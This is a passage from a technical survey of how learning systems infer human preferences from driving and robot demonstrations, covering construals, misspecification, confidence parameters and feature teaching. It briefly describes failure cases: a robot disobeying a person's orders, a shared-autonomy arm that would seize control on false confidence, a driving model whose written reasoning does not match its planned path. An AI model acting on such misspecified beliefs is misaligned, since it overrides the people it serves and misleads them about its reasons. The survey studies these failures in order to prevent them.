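*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the driver's concept. It labels each visible thing in a scene as active if it affects what the car is doing now, dormant if it doesn't but soon could, and a distractor if it has no plausible influence. A pedestrian waiting beside a crossing is dormant. Thirteen models, ten of them built for driving, answered 7,285 questions about such scenes. The best model got 70.6 percent right, compared with 45.8 percent for guessing. The average score on questions about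 dormant things was 48.5 percent. However, "soon" means within half a second, and the labels cover only visible things, so the child behind the van would not be labeled.

Across the thirteen models, the correlation between correct answers and error in the planned path was only −0.1. It should be strongly negative if the same understanding supported both, though thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link. Training for driving also seems to reduce understanding somewhat. Four driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points below their matched general models, and the loss was smallest where training had graded the answers separately from the driving. In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced one driving model's written reasoning with reasoning for a contradictory manoeuvre, and the model's planned path did not change.

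Most of these models are small, and stronger ones may do better. Chembu and colleagues' labeling process gives one hint about larger models. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger general model, drafted the labels, and human reviewers had to correct them for 46 percent of the scenes. Its most common error was marking a distractor as a cause, although the prompts may have contributed.

All three driving studies test plans or answers, and none of them fits a reward to a person's driving. A direct test would fit one using a pretrained model's features and then edit the film. Removing the ball but leaving the vans should raise the learned reward for passing at 50 km/h. If the reward rises only when the vans are removed, it depends on the vans rather than the ball.

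## When the human's picture of the situation is simpler than the machine's

A driver checks her mirrors, sees nothing, and starts to move into the next lane. A car in her blind spot has to brake hard. Her car's sensors have tracked that car for ten seconds, and the program that learns from her driving has a feature for the distance to it. If the program assumes that she knew about the car, it will conclude that she doesn't mind cutting in on people, or even that she wanted to hit the car. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give this example and argue that a machine has to work out how people understood a situation before it can work out what they value.

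The mistake does more harm when the learner infers a reward than when it copies actions. A program that copies her will cut in about as often as she does, but one that infers a reward may infer that cutting in is acceptable and do it to every car in its way, including those it detects clearly.

### What people leave out

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) defines a construal, the simplified model on which a person plans, as a subset of the cause-and-effect relations in a situation. In the paper's example, someone dragging a coffee table across a living room has thought about how the table will move but not about the couch behind her. Her plan is good for the room as she pictures it, but she backs into the couch.

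Ho and colleagues propose that people choose construals by weighing usefulness against effort:

value of a construal = return of the resulting plan in the real situation − number of relations included

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) apply this to overtaking in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. There are three other cars: the one the driver wants to pass, one in the passing lane, and one parked at the roadside. The best construal leaves out only the parked car, because ignoring it saves effort and changes nothing, while ignoring the car in the passing lane could cause a crash.

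To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that, according to the theory, they should include. To separate importance from nearness, the researchers used another set of mazes in which some important obstacles lay far from the best route. The theory still predicted which obstacles people remembered. It also helped explain the results after the researchers accounted for the memories of people who had only looked at the same mazes or followed a marked trail through them.

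This is good evidence that people simplify, but it is also fairly reassuring for IRL. The formula counts each detail as one unit of effort, so the best construal never loses more than one unit of return for each detail it omits. A driver who ignores an irrelevant parked car drives just as she would have if she had noticed it, so the learner infers the right reward even if it wrongly assumes she noticed the car.

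The car in the blind spot matters a lot, so effort alone doesn't explain why she left it out. Banerjee and colleagues therefore add a bias term to the value of each construal to account for habits and eye-catching features, such as the colour of an orange traffic cone. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it even when it is dangerous, which is the kind of omission that can mislead a system learning from their driving.

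### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Standard IRL can be written as a calculation of how probable each reward is, given the recorded drive τ. Rane and colleagues put it beside a version that also allows for a construal:

reward only: P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R, T) · P(R)

reward and construal: P(R, T̃ | τ) ∝ P(τ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

T stands for the true transition probabilities, and T̃ for the ones the driver used to plan. The left side is the posterior, the probability after seeing the drive. On the right, the first factor is the probability of the drive under the noisily rational model, and the second is the prior, the probability before seeing the drive. In the first line, the driver plans with T, where moving over leads to a collision unless somebody brakes. In the second line, the driver may instead plan with a T̃ in which the lane is empty. Summing the joint posterior over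 every T̃ gives the probability of each reward.

Suppose that merging is worth 1 point to any driver, and that hitting another car costs a careful driver 10 points and an indifferent driver nothing. One driver in a hundred is indifferent, and drivers overlook a car in this position 5 percent of the time. With β = 1, the joint calculation looks like this:

| Driver | Noticed the car? | Prior | Chance of merging | Prior × chance |
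|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 94.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Careful | No | 4.95% | 73% | 3.62% |
| Indifferent | Either | 1% | 73% | 0.73% |

The last column adds up to 4.36 percent, of which the indifferent driver accounts for 0.73, so the joint learner puts the probability that she is indifferent at 17 percent. The reward-only learner has no row for a careful driver who didn't notice the car. Its only alternative to indifference is a careful driver deliberately pulling out in front of a car, which is so unlikely that the learner puts the probability of indifference at 98 percent.

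### How large the error can be

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the damage. Take the policies that the two methods learn and compare their true returns. The gap is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁

Here |R|max is the size of the largest reward. The last factor adds up the differences between the true and the construed probabilities of every next state, for whichever state and action make the sum largest. It equals 0.1 if the person thinks one outcome is 5 percentage points less likely than it is and another 5 points more likely. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is

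0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9

All returns in this case lie between −10 and 10, so an error of 0.1 about the next state changes the expected return by at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. If the error recurs at every step, the discounted total can be ten times that, or 9, which is almost half the full range. The formula contains a square because of these two factors of 10, one from the largest possible return and one from the repeated error.

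The bound is uninformative for differences above about 0.22, because it then allows a gap of more than 20, which is impossible. When a driver is certain that an occupied lane is empty, the difference is 2, the largest possible.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) derives the bound for an expert who actually acts in a different environment, such as a demonstrator whose car handles differently. In its worked example, the expert's best action usually leads to a good state but sometimes slips into a bad one, and both states are permanent. In the learner's environment, the action never slips. To match the expert's totals, the learner has to choose the bad state on purpose as often as the expert slipped into it. If the expert slips 5 percent of the time, the difference is again 0.1, but the learner loses only 0.9, because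 the mismatch matters once instead of at every step.

A driver with a mistaken belief is in the same world as the learner, and the recording shows what really happened to her. Viano and colleagues analysed a slightly different case, so their formula is more useful as a guide to how quickly the possible damage grows than as a forecast for any particular driver.

### The maze experiment

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Rane and colleagues start from a story about Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food place, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She doesn't know that any of the buildings are unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings might think she prefers the fast-food place.

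In the experiment, the city is a grid with a pink goal, a yellow goal, and square blue blocks. Some blocks have a light blue notch that a person can walk through. Four simulated demonstrators each navigate three such grids. Two use the notches, and two treat every block as solid. In each pair, one prefers the pink goal and the other prefers the yellow goal.

The hard case is the demonstrator who prefers pink but overlooks the notches. She can reach the pink goal without a notch in only one of the three grids, so she goes there in that grid and settles for yellow in the other two. Two trips favour yellow and one favours pink, so the reward-only learner treats the pink trip as noise and confidently concludes that she prefers yellow. The joint learner correctly infers that she prefers pink, because a person who likes pink and overlooks notches would make all three trips.

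Rane and colleagues then showed the same trips to 100 people and asked them which goal each demonstrator preferred. In the hard case, 70 percent answered correctly, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 percent did. The joint learner's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the reward-only learner. But each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so a correlation of 0.76 could easily arise by chance.

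The test also favoured the joint learner, which had to consider only whether a demonstrator used notches, and one of those two possibilities was always exactly right. The human participants were helped by instructions saying that the notches can be hard to see, and that people always go to their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. The experiment therefore shows that most people can reason from these assumptions, but not that they would make them unprompted. Even with this help, three in ten got the hard case wrong. Rane and colleagues say that a hard-coded list of construals like theirs would clearly be insufficient in the real world, where a person might overlook almost anything.

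### Inattentive drivers in simulation

Banerjee and colleagues moved closer to real driving, but they simplified the problem in another way by giving the learner the reward, so that it has to infer only what the driver tends to overlook. Their first test used a small grid with traffic cones, parked cars, and patches of ice on which a car slips sideways 40 percent of the time. A simulated driver that tended to ignore ice drove across the grid a hundred times.

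They then asked whether standard IRL could explain this driving as a preference. They gave the learner the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, assume random errors, and change the discount factor. Its best explanation was still poor. The real driver had used two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one used mainly the first, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

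Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scene where this would happen, and they allowed only a few kinds of bonus. The limit matters because a reward with enough freedom can fit any behavior. As Rawat and Rust point out, taking the logarithm of how often a person chooses each action in each state gives a reward that reproduces those choices perfectly. But such a reward only records what the person did, so it would be a poor guide on a road with the ice in different places.

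Across 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues inferred the tendency to notice or ignore cones and ice quite well, but not the tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers biased against noticing parked cars usually took them into account, so the bias had little effect on how they drove.

The second test used ten scenes of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, in which overlooking the wrong vehicle could lead to a crash. From 80 short drives, about 12 minutes in total, the method reliably recovered three biases of a simulated driver, such as how much she attended to vehicles heading in a different direction from her. But each simulated driver chose what to notice at the start of a scene and kept to that choice throughout. Real drivers shift their attention all the time, and the method has not been tested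 on them. Inferring the reward and the biases together in traffic, as Rane and colleagues did in their mazes, remains future work.

### Strange beliefs or strange preferences

The main objection to joint inference is that behaviour alone may not determine the reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her mistakes and biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. Even a complete record of everything she would ever do therefore can't rule out any reward.

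Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the driver wants nothing and her planner just happens to produce these actions. Another is that she is rewarded for whatever she does and always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward. Both are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of her biases is, so it is longer.

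Reversing both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Favouring simpler explanations can't distinguish a driver who hates collisions and is good at avoiding them from one who loves collisions and is terrible at causing them. For any policy a machine adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour gives that policy at least half the greatest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that the sensible account is complex, and they need a "reasonable" programming language in which to measure simplicity. Their objection also depends on allowing every conceivable planner. Rane and colleagues allow only people who pursue their goals more or less competently in the situation as they understand it, which excludes the driver who keeps trying to crash and failing.

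A narrower version of the problem remains even for sensible planners. Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in the model that economists use. If a person has 10 possible states and 3 actions in each, her behaviour consists of 20 independent probabilities, two per state. By their count, her discount factor, rewards and beliefs about what happens next amount to 321 unknowns. Without further assumptions, many combinations of beliefs and rewards must fit the same behaviour.

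Economists usually get round this by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct. That assumption fails in the blind spot. Rawat and Rust add that even IRL methods that never estimate transition probabilities make it implicitly. When the reward is known, researchers can infer beliefs instead. They have estimated what professional tennis players believe about their serves, because it is safe to assume that the players want to win the game. This approach does not work for a driver whose preferences are what we are trying to learn.

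Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give a simple example of the ambiguity. Someone takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café. She may be avoiding a doughnut shop that would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was sure the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she knew it was closed. Their program leaves both explanations open, and the people they asked about such routes also gave a range of explanations.

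### What can separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a learner needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from watching them. They point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions. In the merging example, the assumption is that drivers miss a car in that position 5 percent of the time. If the figure were 0.1 percent, the joint learner would put the probability of indifference at 90 percent instead of 17. The figure has to come from outside the recorded drive, for instance from studies of how often drivers check their blind spots. The theory of construals alone can't provide it, because without a bias term the theory predicts that the driver would notice a car that matters so much to her plan.

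Varied situations also help. Suppose the same driver waits on three other occasions for a car that is plainly visible beside her. An indifferent driver would wait only 27 percent of the time, so these three waits raise the probability that she is careful from 83 percent to over 99. In the mazes, variety came from the grid in which the pink goal was reachable without a notch. Without that grid, a demonstrator who overlooked the notches would have gone to yellow every time, whichever colour she preferred.

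More examples of the same situation are less useful, and their interpretation depends on whether the driver's oversights are independent accidents or a habit. Suppose she cuts in on a second car in her blind spot. If each oversight is an independent accident, the probability that she is indifferent rises from 17 to 80 percent. But if the oversights come from the 5 percent of drivers who never check their blind spot, the second incident adds no evidence and the probability stays at 17 percent. A learner that mistakes such a habit for independent accidents will overestimate the probability that the driver is indifferent.

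The best evidence is often about what the person knew. A camera facing the driver could show that she never turned her head. If that raised the chance that she had missed the car to 60 percent, the probability of indifference would fall below 2 percent. Banerjee and colleagues note that recent models of drivers' attention use eye movements and reaction times. In one of the maze experiments by Ho and colleagues, participants had to uncover each obstacle with the mouse before they could see it. What they uncovered, and how long they looked at it, matched the construals the theory predicted. Gaze is weaker evidence on the road, because a driver can look straight at a cyclist without noticing him. Her reaction when the other car sounds its horn may be better evidence. If she swerves back at once, she almost certainly hadn't known the car was there. The learner could also ask her.

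Time can help too, if people find out about their mistakes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning how to act. They first assume only that the learner's average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by copying her latest choice in each situation. But no method can reliably recover the full reward, because once she has settled on the best option, her choices no longer show how bad the others were. If she is instead noisily rational and her estimates of each action's value become accurate, her occasional lapses show how she ranks the alternatives, and the observer can recover much more.

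Both results assume that she sees the reward for each action after taking it, but a driver often doesn't. If the car in her blind spot brakes in time and nobody sounds a horn, she never learns that she made a mistake, and her hundredth merge is no better evidence than her first.

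## How a learner can tell that its features are inadequate

Most of the remedies so far rely on somebody who already suspects what is wrong, such as an engineer who knows that drivers react to indicator lights, but often nobody does. If the learner could at least detect that its features do not explain the person's behaviour, it could stop and ask before acting on a wrong reward.

### Why confidence is not a good sign

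The probabilities a learner assigns to the rewards it can express must add up to 1, even if all of those rewards are wrong. So a learner that acts cautiously while several rewards remain plausible can still become confident in a wrong one.

Suppose a driver slows down whenever a child might step out, which happens on three streets out of ten. The learner has no feature for children and considers only two rewards, one that gives a point for slowing down on a clear street and one that gives a point for keeping up speed. With β, the driver's assumed reliability, set to 2.2, the learner expects her to pick the option she prefers 90 percent of the time.

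| Reward | Predicted chance of slowing down | Probability of the ten recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers slow | 90% | 0.9³ × 0.1⁷ ≈ 0.00000007 |
| Prefers fast | 10% | 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.0005 |

The second reward makes the record 6,561 times as probable as the first does. A learner that started with even odds now assigns 99.98 percent probability to her liking fast driving, and a car with that reward would not slow down for children.

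Bayesian inference behaves this way in general. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, under suitable conditions, belief concentrates on whichever available hypotheses are closest to the truth. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much worse a hypothesis predicts the data than the true probabilities would. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an example much like the one above, with two candidate hypotheses, neither of them true. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points out that more data generally does not help, because it reduces the influence of a bad prior but not of a bad model.

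The learner can even become certain of one candidate reward when both are equally wrong, as they would be if the driver slowed on half of all streets. Over a hundred streets, a split of 45 to 55 is quite ordinary, and it would give odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favor of one candidate. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes the same effect with candidate probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

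We can detect the error by checking how well the winning reward predicts the data, instead of whether it fits better than its rival. Over a hundred streets, "prefers fast" predicts about ten slowdowns, give or take three. The driver slows thirty times, which would happen in only about one in forty million such records if "prefers fast" were correct.

### Reading β as a measure of fit

A learner can build this check into the inference by estimating β instead of fixing it. In the example, "prefers fast" fits best at β = 0.85, where it predicts slowing on 30 percent of streets. "Prefers slow" fits best at β = 0, where it predicts slowing on 50 percent. The wrong reward, "prefers fast", still fits better than "prefers slow", but its β is well below the 2.2 that the learner expected.

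The learner also becomes less confident. When each reward uses its best β, the odds after ten streets are only 2.3 to one instead of 6,561 to one. After a hundred streets they are about 3,700 to one, so a lower β delays the false confidence but doesn't prevent it.

Earlier work had used β in this way to judge how far a robot should trust its predictions of where pedestrians will walk. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, applied the idea to a robot arm that learns a reward from a person's pushes. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to full demonstrations. They infer the reward weights w and β together from a demonstration τ:

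P(w, β | τ) ∝ P(τ | w, β) · P(w, β)

All weight vectors have length 1 so that their β values can be compared. The robot finds the most probable β for each weight vector. If all of these values are below a chosen threshold, none of the robot's rewards explains the demonstration well.

How a learner should respond to inadequate features depends on the setting. A robot that shares a task with someone can stop and ask, while one that is carrying out an assigned task can ignore the input. The learner can also use the joint probabilities of β and the weights, in which case a demonstration with β near 0 hardly changes its beliefs about the weights. Statisticians use a similar method, reviewed by Jewson, in which they raise the likelihood to a power below 1 so that data counts for less when the model is doubtful.

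Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, compared the two kinds of confidence using a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer towards one of two known goals. When they gave it a perfect path to a third goal that it didn't know about, its belief in one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that relied on that belief would have taken all control away from the person. But the estimated β stayed low for both known goals, so a robot that relied on β would have left the person in charge.

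### Demonstrations with a cup of coffee

In the 2020 experiments, twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: the movement's efficiency, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues limited the possible rewards to 19 weight vectors and β to nine values between 0.01 and 100.

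When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, and pooling all twelve lowered the most probable β from about 100 to about 1, though the correct weights were still the most probable. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability spread over all 19 weight vectors at the lowest values of β. Pooling the twelve demonstrations made the low values even more probable.

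### Corrections by hand

When a person pushes a moving arm, the robot has no time for the full calculation. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was. Let u be the push and u* the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Then, with k the number of dimensions of the push,

β = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height, and someone pushes with a strength of 5 in arbitrary units. If she pushes almost straight down, a directly downward push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup as much, and with k = 7 the estimate is 7 / (2 × 0.99) ≈ 3.5. If she pushes mostly sideways, a downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup as much, and the estimate is 7 / (2 × 24) ≈ 0.15, so she was probably not trying to change the height.

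To find out which values of β are normal, the researchers asked twelve people to correct one feature at a time, either the cup's height, its angle, or its distance from the person. They then calculated β as if the robot had that feature and as if it lacked it. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017), though it varied widely because some people pushed more skilfully than others. Without the feature, β was near zero. The robot can use these two distributions to estimate how likely it is that its features explain a new push. It learns less when this probability is lower, so a push that its features almost certainly cannot explain barely changes the weights.

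Another twelve people compared this method with a robot that learned fully from every push. The arm carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and for each error the robot either had the relevant feature or lacked it. Everyone used both methods in random order, without knowing how they worked.

| | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between actual and desired movement | No significant difference (p = 0.999) | Smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
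| Wandering of the learned weights | No significant difference (p = 0.16) | Less with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate it differently on how well the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright under either method. Estimating β only stops it from learning something false about the cup's height.

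### Clumsy people and missing features

A low β may also mean that the person is bad at the task. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish inadequate features from a wrong model of how people act. A driver who cuts in on a car in her blind spot would get a low β even if the learner had every feature she cares about.

It can be hard to tell inadequate features from poor demonstrations. In one experiment, researchers asked people to keep a cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature that added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path. The best movement by that measure was to drop the cup to table height at once and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, which is what most of us would mean by the request, so their demonstrations looked clumsy by the robot's measure. The fault lay more in the designer's formula than in the people.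 A single demonstration did not clearly identify the right weights, but all twelve together did, with a reasonably high β.

More demonstrations can help separate the two explanations. Pooling demonstrations produced a clear answer with the table, but with the missing body feature it made the robot less confident in all of its rewards. A designer could also compare the same person across tasks. If a driver's β is high on motorways and low on residential streets, general clumsiness doesn't explain the difference well, although residential streets may simply be harder.

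The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous. With many features, some combination of weights will fit almost any single demonstration fairly well, so the learner treats the remaining error as slight noise. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check with the same weakness. In the paper, a robot infers a reward from a person's orders and may disobey an order that scores badly under that reward. When the robot lacks features, it disobeys more often than it should. The check therefore makes it obey the first ten orders regardless, and tests whether weights fitted to a single order would reproduce that order. If the weights often fail to do so, the robot probably lacks features and should keep obeying.

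Suppose speed is the only feature and the options are 30, 40 and 50 km/h. A preference for higher speeds favours 50 and a preference for lower speeds favours 30. Neither makes 40 the best choice, so an order to drive at 40 shows that a feature is missing or that the person made a mistake. In simulation, checking for orders that no preference explains improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. But with ten options, nine unrelated features are enough to make every option the best under some weights. The check then never detects a problem, even if the learner lacks the one feature that matters.

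Milli and colleagues also found that extra features did much less harm than missing ones, and they recommend including too many features rather than too few. But their extra features were random numbers unrelated to the relevant ones, so the simulation left out the spurious correlations that make extra features risky in real recordings.

### Features that vary too much

A single β covers the whole demonstration, so it gives no hint as to which feature is the problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives each feature its own β, which represents how consistently the person attended to it:

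P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + β_k w_k φ_k(τ))

The method looks for features that vary widely from one demonstration to the next. Suppose a driver passes four cyclists at distances of 1.5, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4 metres, and four parked cars at 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.5 metres. The variance is about 0.007 for the cyclists and 0.31 for the parked cars. She was evidently controlling her distance from the cyclists but not from the parked cars.

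Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot needs a baseline. This comes from simulated demonstrators who attend to different subsets of the features, which show how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when she doesn't. The robot then finds the subset of neglected features that best matches the variances it observed. It names them in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests demonstrations that focus on them. When it fits the reward, it relies little on the old demonstrations for the neglected features and heavily on the new ones.

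However, wide variation has two possible causes. The formula contains only the product of β and w, which is zero if the driver doesn't care about parked cars and also if she cares but wasn't paying attention. *Robots That Know What to Ask* states that demonstrations alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the robot has to ask. To avoid pointless questions, it first uses a language model, GPT-5.2, to discard features that a typical person would consider unimportant for the task. This could also discard a feature that matters only to this driver.

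In simulation, a robot arm carrying a coffee cup started with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four relevant features. With up to five more demonstrations, the method recovered the reward better than random requests did, whichever feature was neglected. It generally still did better when two features were neglected and when four irrelevant objects were on the table.

The evidence from people is weaker. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed them the movement it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure about. In the third condition the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test detection. On a scale where 1 is the full range of true rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its learned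 movement.

Much of this difference came from the fitting. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations for the named feature also made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. They argue, reasonably, that the weighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to focus on. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it.

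People also understood the request in different ways. When told that the robot was unsure about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and others moved as far away as they could. When the named feature was distance to a person, its standard deviation was 0.099 with guidance and 0.022 without. The method's criterion therefore indicated less attention to the feature than before, even though people were now concentrating on it.

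### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose pairs of movements and ask the person which one she prefers. This may work better than asking for another demonstration if she found a feature hard to demonstrate the first time. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the pair for which her answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one whose movements differ in a neglected feature.

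In simulation, this approach recovered 13 percent more reward after five questions than a standard method that trusted all the demonstrations equally. In a study with twelve people, both the corrected starting point and a sentence naming the neglected feature improved the result. Participants reported far less physical effort than people who had given demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 on the same scale), but overall workload did not differ significantly. Here too, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. If the robot wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards useful information.

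Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single neglected feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined, because answers about distance to the laptop contain no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

### When the missing feature accompanies a known one

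All these questions concern features the robot already has. A robot without a feature for children cannot measure how much the driver's caution around children varies, so only a low β could reveal that the feature is missing, and β will not always be low.

Suppose the learner in the first example also has a feature for parked vans, and vans line exactly the three streets where a child might step out. A reward for slowing down near vans predicts all ten choices. At β = 2.2 it makes them 729 times as probable as "prefers fast" does, and since it never makes a wrong prediction, the best-fitting β has no upper limit. If the driver always slows to about the same speed, her speed past vans will hardly vary, so the variance test will classify the van feature as well taught. The fitted β and the variance test both indicate that the features are adequate, and a thousand more streets of the same kind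 would only strengthen both signals.

Bobu and colleagues found this with their robot arm when they again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of the resulting paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot interpreted one of these, with high confidence, as an attempt to protect the laptop. Other people took a shorter path without avoiding the laptop, and their demonstrations lowered β when the researchers pooled all twelve. If everyone had taken a path that avoided the laptop, the data would not have revealed the mistake.

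They add that the robot may still do its original task well by relying on the correlated feature. This may be true while the laptop stays where it is, but if someone moves it to the other side of the table, the robot could carry hot coffee right past the person to avoid it.

Demonstrations with the laptop in several places would expose the error, but the robot has no reason to request them, because its explanation already fits the demonstrations it has. A person could catch the mistake if the robot told her what it had concluded. Telling her in words may work better than showing her the movement it has learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, people who only watched the robot's learned movement often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

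## Teaching the learner the missing concept

A driver who finds out that her car has learned to slow down for parked vans can tell it that she was slowing down for children. The car then needs a way to measure the concept she has in mind, and she may have to help provide one.

### Choosing which feature to add

When a learner lacks several features and each takes money or effort to add, the teacher has to decide which to add first. Haug and colleagues propose a greedy rule based on teaching risk, which measures how much of the true reward lies in directions the learner cannot perceive. In each round, the teacher works out what the risk would be after adding each feature from a fixed list, and adds the one that lowers it most. The learner then tries again to match the demonstrations. Adding a feature may mean pointing out a quantity that a human learner had ignored, or installing a sensor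 in a car.

In the earlier example, the driver's weights were 0.6 for progress, 0 for room around harmless clutter, and 0.8 for room around a child. Suppose the car starts with progress alone and nobody can build a child detector, so the list contains only a clutter detector and the blended measurement (0, 0.8, 0.6), which responds to both clutter and children.

| Features the car has | Teaching risk |
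|---|---|
| Progress | 0.80 |
| Progress and clutter | 0.80 |
| Progress and the blend | 0.64 |
| Progress, the blend and clutter | 0 |

The rule picks the blend first. It picks the clutter detector next, even though the driver doesn't care about clutter, because the car can then subtract the clutter from the blend to isolate the child. Ranking features by how much the driver cares about them would have put the clutter detector last.

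The rule ignores how strongly a feature registers, so it would rate the faint child feature from the earlier example as highly as a clear one.

Haug and colleagues first tried the rule on small grids where a few blocks of cells had large rewards or penalties and the rest had almost none. The learner began with five random features. In most of the 100 runs, the rule first selected a sensible feature to teach, one that identified a block with a large reward or penalty.

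They then compared the greedy rule with two alternatives on 100 larger random grids, each with 70 random features to choose from. The rule did significantly better than adding features at random. The other alternative was to simulate the learner's training with each remaining feature and add whichever performed best. This did slightly better than the greedy rule but was very slow, since the first round alone takes 70 simulated trainings.

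To simulate the learner, the teacher must also know how it learns. If she knows only that it matches feature totals, her simulated learner and the real one may settle on different policies that the learner cannot tell apart, like the mirror-image policies in the corridor. The greedy rule needs only the true weights and the set of changes the learner cannot detect, but few human teachers know the true weights. The rule can also choose only among features that somebody has already thought of and can build.

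### Showing a feature on its own

A person can also create a new feature by demonstrating it separately from the task. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for a robot arm, for use when a low β indicates that the arm's features don't explain a person's push. The robot then prompts the person for feature traces, in which she guides the arm from a situation where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, she holds the arm above the laptop and then moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The standard remedy at the time was to ask for more demonstrations of the whole task and let a neural network find the missing feature in them.

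The robot doesn't need to know the feature's value at any point on the trace, only that it keeps falling. A neural network φ assigns each state s a value, and the model of the person's trace is again noisily rational:

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

Every earlier state on a trace should have more of the feature than every later one. The starting states of different traces should have about the same value as each other, and so should the end states. Training minimises

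− Σ log P(s > s′) − ½ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

where the first sum runs over the ordered pairs and the second over the pairs that should be equal. Each term in the second sum is smallest when the two values are the same.

This produces a lot of data with little effort. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, and adding 45 pairs of starting states and 45 pairs of end states brings the total to 7,500 comparisons. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to its list, goes back to the push it could not explain, and updates its weights.

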